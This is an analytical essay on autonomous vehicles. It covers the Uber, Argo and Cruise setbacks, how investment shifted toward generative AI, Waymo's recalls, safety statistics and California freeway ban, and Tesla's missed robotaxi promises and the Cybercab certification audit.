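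When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h) and was about 22 metres away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car needed about 27 metres to stop. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car only gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. If braking at the limit had taken effect the instant the software detected the emergency, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car had been 74 metres away, with ample room to stop.

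Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and was relying on the operator, who was looking at a phone. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. People who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, an effect called automation complacency. A human fallback therefore becomes less dependable as the system improves, unless the company keeps the person alert.

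People cross roads between crosswalks every day, but Uber was testing on public roads with software that could not yet handle this. Uber lost trust immediately. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and Uber did not let its cars drive themselves on public roads anywhere until December 2018.

In April 2019, thirteen months after the death, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank still agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber kept the unit until December 2020, when the self-driving company Aurora acquired it for $4 billion, according to The Robot Report. Uber received shares instead of cash and also invested $400 million in Aurora. Interest rates were then close to zero, so a generally high cost of capital cannot explain the sale. But Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, the pandemic had cut demand for rides, and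 the company had promised investors a profit, by its own adjusted measure, before the end of 2021, so an expensive project with no launch date was an obvious thing to cut.

### Argo AI

Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company owned mainly by Ford and Volkswagen, had more than 2,000 workers. In May 2022 it took the safety drivers out of some of its cars in Miami and Austin. Five months later Ford announced that Argo would close, although Argo had not had a fatal crash or a scandal. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion. The write-down required no new cash payment, but it gave Ford a net loss of $827 million for the quarter.

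Ford's executives explained the decision to investors in the *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022). Jim Farley, the chief executive, said the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion or more in Level 4 and that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". Level 4 still needed cheap and reliable sensors, software that could run on an electric car's limited computing power, and neural networks that could drive more safely than people on complex city streets. He added that solving these problems would still not produce a business, because a robotaxi service also needs depots, detailed maps, a large fleet, and human-driven cars for weather the software cannot handle. John Lawler, the finance chief, thought a meaningful business was at least five years away. Level 2 and Level 3 systems could go into cars Ford already sold and start earning money much sooner.

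Ford judged that Argo's technical delay had become too expensive to keep funding. Neither regulators nor a loss of public trust was among these reasons. Argo's plan had depended on raising money from the stock market, which Farley now considered much harder. Fortune (2022) reported that Aurora's shares had fallen about 80% that year, that Intel had listed its driving-technology business Mobileye at less than half the $50 billion it had reportedly wanted, and that Argo could find no other investors. Results across robotics help explain investors' caution. F-Prime counted 46 robotics companies that had gone public since 2019, of which only eight were still independent and worth more than $250 million at the end of 2023.

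Ford had $32 billion in cash, and Lawler told analysts that the company was "not capital constrained". It saw better uses for the money, including a $50 billion electric-vehicle programme. *Ford reports net loss on decision to shift spending from Argo AI* (Lienert and White, 2022) contrasted this with GM, which was increasing its investment in Cruise. GM faced the same interest rates and much the same technical problems, so these did not force Ford's decision.

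### Cruise

Cruise got further than Argo or Uber's unit. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. GM had told investors that Cruise might bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. The car pulled towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

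Unlike the crash in Tempe, the Cruise crash was an edge case. A human driver had caused the first collision, and pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision. A safety driver would probably have known that someone was under the car, but Cruise was operating the car without one, and the remote staff could not intervene in the seconds available.

Cruise then lost regulators' trust through its handling of the accident. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.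 In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (AP, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, 2024). Engineers could correct the technical fault behind the accident with a software update, but without permission to operate, Cruise lost the revenue and road experience it needed to keep up with Waymo.

GM cut Cruise's budget, but invested another $850 million in mid-2024 and restarted some driving with people at the wheel. On 10 December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi work. GM (2024) cited the time and resources needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put GM's investment since 2016 at more than $10 billion. Most of that money was lost, since Cruise had never made a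 profit and GM kept only its engineers and technology for work on driver assistance.

Like Ford, GM was not short of cash. It had announced a $10 billion share buyback in November 2023, less than two months after the collision. GM's reference to competition is also a problem for Marcus's argument. If the gap between demonstration and product had been equally wide for every company, GM would have had no strong competitor to fear. By late 2024 Waymo was carrying passengers in several cities, and GM faced years of further spending just to catch up.

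### The effect of interest rates

In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began raising its main interest rate from near zero. The rate passed 3% before Argo closed and 5% in 2023. Higher rates hurt projects with distant profits most, because investors compare those profits with what the same money could earn elsewhere. A profit of $1 billion due in ten years is worth about $463 million today if investors require a return of 8% a year, but only $295 million if they require 13%. That is a drop of 36%, compared with about 9% for a profit due in two years. The 8% and 13% rates are illustrative, but they show why a five-year delay that investors had tolerated in 2020 looked much worse in 2022, and why Ford preferred driver assistance to robotaxis.

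The effect of the general downturn in technology investment is hard to separate from that of disappointment with self-driving. F-Prime's *From Surge to Sobriety* (2024) describes a downturn that began in 2022 and hit robotics especially hard because robotics companies need so much capital. PitchBook's *Q4 2024 Mobility Tech VC Trends* shows venture investment in transport technology, including food delivery, falling 72%, from $94.0 billion in 2021 to $26.5 billion in 2023, compared with 77% for self-driving in F-Prime's series. If broken promises about driverless cars had been the main cause, investment in delivery and the rest of transport should have fallen noticeably less.

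Still, interest rates can be only part of the explanation. They remained far above their 2021 level when Waymo raised its $5.6 billion in 2024, so investors would still fund a robotaxi company whose service was working. Higher rates seem to have made them less willing to wait for companies that had not reached that point. A private equity lawyer told Vidal and Gupta that such investors now want growth and a way to sell their stake within five to ten years, and have little patience for companies that may need ten to twenty years to earn revenue.

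### Whether the cuts spread to the rest of AI

Three of the argument's four premises fit self-driving fairly well. The gap persisted past the promised dates, Ford and other funders noticed it, and companies like Argo had no other product to support them. The remaining premise is that the loss of confidence spreads to other fields. If it did, investment should have fallen most in self-driving and then in the fields closest to it.

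| Field | 2021 ($ billion) | 2023 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving companies | 9.7 | 2.2 | −77% |
| Sensors, drones and other components | 2.4 | 1.0 | −58% |
| Robots for particular industries | 6.0 | 4.1 | −32% |
| All private investment in AI | 145.4 | 104.3 | −28% |

The figures for AI as a whole are worldwide and come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The others come from F-Prime. The figures follow the order that spillover predicts, but for component makers, lost customers are the more likely cause. A company that makes laser sensors for robotaxis sells fewer when robotaxi companies close, regardless of opinions about AI.

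Robots for particular industries, such as warehouses, hospitals and defence, are a better test because their makers did not depend on self-driving for sales. While investment in self-driving fell by more than half in 2022, investment in these robots rose from $6.0 billion to $6.9 billion, and it did not fall until 2023, when venture investment in general was shrinking. According to F-Prime, the collapse made many investors more cautious about robotics, but it also led experienced founders to leave self-driving and build robots that could reach the market sooner.

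Private investment in AI as a whole also fell in 2022 and 2023, and self-driving can explain only a small part of that. Even if Stanford's total includes every dollar in F-Prime's self-driving series, the $7.5 billion decline in self-driving investment accounts for less than a fifth of the $41 billion decline in the total. Total AI investment then recovered to $151.5 billion in 2024 and jumped to $344.7 billion in 2025, when self-driving companies other than Waymo raised very little.

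Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, was the main reason for the surge. Generative AI companies raised $170.9 billion of the 2025 total. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Ford gave up on Argo, and people could use it immediately. Users usually have time to check a chatbot's answers, so companies could sell chatbots that were much less reliable than a robotaxi has to be. They could also serve new customers over the internet without buying cars or mapping cities. Carmakers, which had funded much of the self-driving work, moved their money to electric vehicles and driver assistance, while cloud companies and technology investors funded the new AI laboratories.

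By 2026 some of the same enthusiasm had returned to self-driving. OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo together raised $156 billion in February, 83% of the world's venture funding that month, according to Fortune's *February was the biggest month in venture history* (2026).

This is good evidence against Marcus's prediction that disappointment over driverless cars might bring down the whole field. It is weaker evidence about the effect of disappointment in general, because self-driving made up no more than about 7% of private AI investment at its peak in 2021. Generative AI made up almost half in 2025. If investors lost confidence in it as much as they did in self-driving, total AI investment would fall by more than a third, even if investment in the rest of AI held steady.

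## Waymo's robotaxi service and the road situations it still fails

Waymo, the competitor that GM gave up trying to catch, began as a Google research project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By late 2026 it was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week, so its demonstrations led to deployment. But its cars had driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through closed freeway lanes, and in November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways.

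### From supervised cars to a public service

By 2013 Google's cars could drive on freeways while an employee supervised them. Such a system is fairly easy to build, but removing the driver is very difficult, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. When Waymo launched a commercial service around Phoenix in December 2018, an employee still sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, as The Truth About Cars' *Work in Progress* (2018) reported. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after the project began. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund.

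| Month | Rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

The 2023 and 2025 figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the latest comes from Waymo's statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Weekly rides grew fivefold in a year, then fivefold again in eleven months, but the next doubling took up to nineteen months. eWeek had projected a million rides a week by early 2026 based on the earlier growth. Waymo aimed for a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to daily.dev's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones*, but in November it was providing little more than half that many.

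Sources differ on how many places Waymo serves. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas and attributes the figure to the company, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) counts 15 metropolitan areas.

### How Waymo makes the problem smaller

Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has mapped in detail. The map stores the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, so the software mainly has to detect whatever moves or has changed. Each car combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that when Waymo trained its models, it found visibility was far better with all three than with one or more missing. Waymo also considers detailed maps necessary, though some rivals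 do not. A map is least useful where roadworks have changed the road since Waymo surveyed it.

When the software cannot work out a situation, the car can ask a remote assistant for help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data, that cars in California stopped for this reason 161,824 times between July and September 2026. That is about four stops per hundred rides, or one every 206 miles. One assistant can serve many cars, because most cars need no help at any given moment. If each stop took three minutes of an assistant's time (an invented figure), the whole state would have kept fewer than four assistants busy around the clock on average, though the company needs enough staff for the busiest moments.

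Waymo also expands its operating domain in steps. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is getting ready to tackle Los Angeles’ freeways* (2025) reported the company's January 2025 announcement that its driverless cars would start using Los Angeles freeways with only employees aboard. That November, Waymo offered freeway rides to customers there and in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Customers in Miami got them in May 2026 and those in Austin in September. This caution delays the benefits of freeways, which make trips much shorter and improve access to airports.

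### School buses, a power cut and floods

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' movements in a new way. Some cars that had stopped correctly for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo reported the fault to the national road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The company updated all 3,067 affected cars that November and later declared a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update rather than a repair visit. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The old feature had been harmless until engineers changed another part of the system,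 much as a new rule in XCON could interfere with an old one.

Most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, so on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Human error caused at least one failure, in January 2026, when a car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote assistant had given it a mistaken answer, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026).

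In December 2025 a fire cut the power to part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at the dark traffic lights. HeadTopics reports that they held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, that Waymo shut down the service, and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. A remote assistant can quickly resolve an edge case like a single dark traffic light, but a power cut creates hundreds of these cases at once, for cars that all run the same software. Average reliability is therefore a poor guide to how the fleet will cope.

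On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but did not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and, while it worked on a permanent solution, used maps and weather controls to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. Its cars still entered flooded streets, so in May Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia. It paused again in San Francisco in November after cars got stuck in floodwater, according to the headline of an Engadget report linked in Binkowski's *Waymo Doesn’t Do Freeways, Can’t Drive In The Rain* (2026).

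### Closed lanes on freeways

Freeways have given Waymo more trouble than city streets. The industry had long expected them to be the easy part of self-driving, since they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across traffic, according to a Verge article quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all |
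| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving and pauses freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars and updates their software |
| Late July | Freeway rides begin to return |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
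| 9 November | Three cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo halts freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 cars |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the source for the spring events. In it, Waymo dates its first return to freeways to 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, over a month later, possibly because the first trips carried no customers. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger in one of the May incidents said that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it.

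The police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the manoeuvre at first but slowing down anyway, because an officer swerving with lights on probably did not want drivers to speed past. On the day of that incident, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the autumn closures.

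California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The November recall covered the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). At the end of November, its cars were still off the freeways.

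The second recall that day concerned how the cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. In May a car had stopped for an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

### Why one repair need not cover the next closure

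The similar incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area seem to have had different causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs at the entrance to a closed ramp. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane, partly because the software gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better sign recognition would not change that weighting. Waymo's first measures, in April, included better awareness of freeway closures. Marking planned roadworks on the map helps only if the plans are accurate and the crew follows them.

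Phil Koopman writes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that with floods, school buses and roadworks alike, Waymo kept operating after a quick repair and the failures resumed. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, doubts that any company can track every road hazard as it arises. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he has suggested that Waymo's trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, may come from its move to software that learns to drive from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Such software can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. Koopman is an outsider, but his diagnosis would explain why repairs do not carry over. An engineer can find and correct a faulty rule, but a learned system needs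 new examples, and nobody can be sure how far it will generalise from them.

Testing cannot fully settle the matter either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the updated cars handle 1,000 closures without a mistake. By the 3/*N* formula for fatal crashes, their failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 500 closures a day could enter about ten closed lanes a week. Even this assumes that the test closures resemble those the cars will meet later.

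High speed leaves less time to recover from such a mistake. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels 31 metres a second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set in Tempe, it needs about 70 metres to stop, compared with 9 metres at 25 mph. During a five-second wait for a remote assistant's answer, it would cover another 156 metres. Andrew Hawkins, The Verge's transport editor, suggests in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that this delay is part of Waymo's problem. It cannot be the whole problem, because a car requests help only when its software detects that something is wrong, so an assistant gets no request if the software misses a closure.

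### The safety record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties. It takes the human figures from police reports and traffic estimates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police.

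| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is therefore wide, about 85% to 99%. The interval for all injuries is narrower, about 79% to 85%, because it is based on more crashes, roughly 183 instead of an expected 1,024. Neither interval includes uncertainty in the human rates, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

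Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, the minimum Kalra and Paddock gave for comparing death rates. But its published comparison does not separate deaths from serious injuries. Waymo also changes its software constantly, and one change caused the school-bus fault, so the older miles are weaker evidence.

IIHS did its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the figure Waymo itself reported. For all such crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.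 IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, because companies don't have to disclose how many miles they drive.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, has objected that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, according to a copy of a Verge article. That fraction matters less than it seems to, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many miles and crashes Waymo has recorded. The article also addresses the objection that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. About half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, so even if every injury happened to someone in the robotaxi, empty cars would explain a reduction of only about half, not 82%. Crashes that injured pedestrians, whose risk depends little on whether the robotaxi is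 carrying a passenger, were down 93%.

A better objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo accepts that its crash statistics compare its cars with actual human driving, not with a sober and attentive driver. The statistics are also of little use in judging the freeway ban, because the human figures exclude freeways and a car that speeds through roadworks without hitting anyone adds only crash-free miles to the record. Waymo's cars can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still be an unacceptable risk to road crews.

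Raw crash counts are a poor guide to how well Waymo's cars drive. Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The count doesn't adjust for how far each company's cars drove, and the company with the largest driverless service will usually have the most crashes. In Los Angeles, Waymo's accidents tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but its rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Companies also have to report small bumps that a human driver would ignore. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 autonomous-vehicle crashes it examined were serious enough for a person to report to the police.

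### The cost of the service

Waymo loses money. Hawkins told KJZZ that it was burning billions of Google's dollars, but the exact amount is not public. Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of several smaller businesses in a segment called Other Bets, which had an operating loss of $4.4 billion in 2024. Investors still funded Waymo in the $16 billion round of early 2026, which valued it at $126 billion. The full cost of a car with its sensors is not public either, so outsiders cannot calculate the profit or loss on a ride.

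Half a million rides a week among 4,488 cars is about 16 rides per car per day. If the average fare were $20 (an invented figure), the service would take in about $520 million a year. Waymo would have to pay for cars, electricity, cleaning, depots, maps, remote assistants and engineers out of that. To eliminate losses in the billions, it would then need several times as many rides, much lower costs, or both.

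The California data suggest that more cars do not necessarily bring more revenue. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles with no passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. The fleet therefore drove 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger, up from 1.70. If costs rise in proportion to distance, each passenger mile cost Waymo about 13% more. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo was moving cars into new territory, or that it had not yet recovered from the freeway pause.

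Unsolved edge cases probably reduced revenue too. California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, when Waymo's freeway service was suspended or only starting to return, and rose to a record 357,000 in September. Other things changed over those months, so the pause may explain only part of the difference. If California's ban lasts, trips in the Bay Area and Los Angeles will be slower, and Waymo will have to keep paying for freeway tests that earn nothing. Trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin will also be slower while Waymo's own pause continues.

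Alphabet could bear such delays because it had large profits from advertising. Ford gave up on Argo five years after committing its first billion dollars. Google's project was five years old in 2014, when it had no commercial service and was still six years from its first public driverless rides. Waymo's survival is poor evidence that investors in general tolerate a long gap between demonstration and product, because for most of that time the money came from an owner that did not need the product to succeed. Outside investors joined later and put in the largest sums once they could examine a growing service. Most of the freeway and flood failures came after the early 2026 round, so it is not yet clear how much those investors will mind them.

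## Tesla's ten years of promised self-driving

Unlike Waymo's outside investors, shareholders in Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, had no driverless service to examine until 2026. Musk missed most of his deadlines for one, yet the share price rose about thirtyfold between October 2016 and December 2026.

### The 2016 video and the promises that followed

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every new car it built had the hardware for full self-driving, and it began selling the future software as an option. It also released a video of a Model X driving through suburban California and parking itself. Tesla wrote in the video's opening text that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

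Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI software, testified about the filming in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The car had followed a route from Menlo Park to Palo Alto using a 3D map that the team had made beforehand, which customers' cars did not have. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the team had wanted to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could buy in 2016, but Tesla did not explain this to viewers.

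| Date | Promise | What Tesla delivered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | No robotaxis; a few customers began testing a driver aid for city streets in October 2020 |
| January 2021 | Cars will drive themselves more reliably than people that year | Supervised test software for selected customers |
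| January 2022 | Self-driving safer than a human that year | Supervised software for all North American buyers of the option |
| October 2024 | Customers' cars will drive unsupervised in Texas and California in 2025 | No unsupervised driving for owners |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin with safety monitors, and in the San Francisco Bay Area with drivers |
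| January 2026 | Seven more markets by mid-2026 | Dallas and Houston in April; Miami, Orlando and Tampa by late July |

*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) gives the last two targets. Phoenix and Las Vegas, the other two markets on the 2026 list, still had no service in October. Musk did keep some promises. The Austin service opened in June 2025, the month he had named. In 2024 he said that Tesla would start building the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, before 2027, and production began in April 2026. In December he set a new target, announcing that Teslas will be able to drive themselves everywhere in 2027, according to *Tesla-Aktie schwächer* (finanzen.at, 2026).

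### Cameras without lidar

Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and has argued that it costs too much and that cars, like people, can drive by sight.

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so Tesla's software has to infer distance. It can compare overlapping views, track how objects shift between frames, and use what it has learned about the usual size of cars and people. Lidar measures distance directly. Boshouwers, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, lists critics' objections to relying on cameras: the sun can blind them, fog or snow can obstruct them, and a white truck against a bright sky is hard to make out. A Tesla has no second kind of sensor to detect what its cameras miss.

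In early 2024 Tesla began giving customers software in which a neural network turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. The network, which engineers train on recordings of human driving, replaced hundreds of thousands of lines of hand-written code.

Cheap sensors can go into every car, and a system that needs no detailed map could in principle work on any road. Customers' cars also record rare situations. Tesla says its US owners manually drive over 30 billion miles a year. At that mileage, a situation that occurs once in ten million miles would come up about 3,000 times a year, while a small test fleet might drive for years before encountering it once. But engineers still have to find the useful recordings, retrain the network and check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else.

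NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software fails to detect when the cameras cannot see well and to warn the driver in time. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency told Tesla that it had upgraded this inquiry. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a second inquiry, into possible traffic violations and how the software responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

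### A driver aid and a driverless car

Tesla sells a Level 2 driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system chooses the route, but the driver remains responsible for the car. In a robotaxi without a safety monitor, nobody inside is responsible for it.

An owner can easily underestimate this difference. If the software makes one dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see a mistake about every five months and might reasonably think the car is almost ready to drive unsupervised. US drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, according to Jacobs. If every mistake by an unsupervised car caused a crash, the car would crash a hundred times as often as those drivers.

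Tesla argues that FSD is already much safer than manual driving, because its cars have fewer collisions per mile with the software engaged. That collision rate reflects the software and the driver together, so it doesn't show how well the software would drive alone. Drivers choose when to engage FSD and can take over when they feel uneasy. Tesla also compares its cars with a US average, which it calculates from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. It admits that its assumptions could skew that average in either direction.

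### Robotaxis in Texas and Florida

Tesla opened its Austin service to invited passengers in June 2025, using Model Y cars with a safety monitor aboard. Within weeks, NHTSA asked about videos of the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Musk had promised 1,000 cars in Austin within a few months, but EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) put the fleet at about 45 in February 2026.

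Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reported that Tesla removed the safety monitors from "a few" Austin cars in January 2026. Tesla began unsupervised service in Dallas and Houston that April and then expanded into Florida. Its first robotaxi safety report, summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), lists 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October, more than two thirds of them in Austin. Waymo drove about as many miles as that total every nine days in California alone that summer. However, Tesla's total was growing fast, from 380,000 miles in late July (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) to a million on 3 September.

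These cars still have a human fallback outside the vehicle. Waymo's remote assistants advise the software, but Tesla's remote operators can also steer and brake. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a July 2025 crash in which an operator took over at a monitor's request, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence. Engadget also reports that a Reuters reporter's five-mile trip across Dallas, normally a 20-minute drive, took nearly two hours in all.

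On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. Public rides in Dallas followed on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). On 17 November Texas's register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas, including 773 Cybercabs. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car does not necessarily carry riders. Over 50 Cybercabs were in a Dallas car park just before the launch there.

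### The audit of the Cybercab

US carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification on the day the service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles, of which only "a small number" had entered service. Investigators are examining how much Tesla's certification relied on the company deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

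One federal safety standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and the Cybercab has no pedals. A week after opening the audit, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got about four, and replied by 30 October. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla's public filing is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

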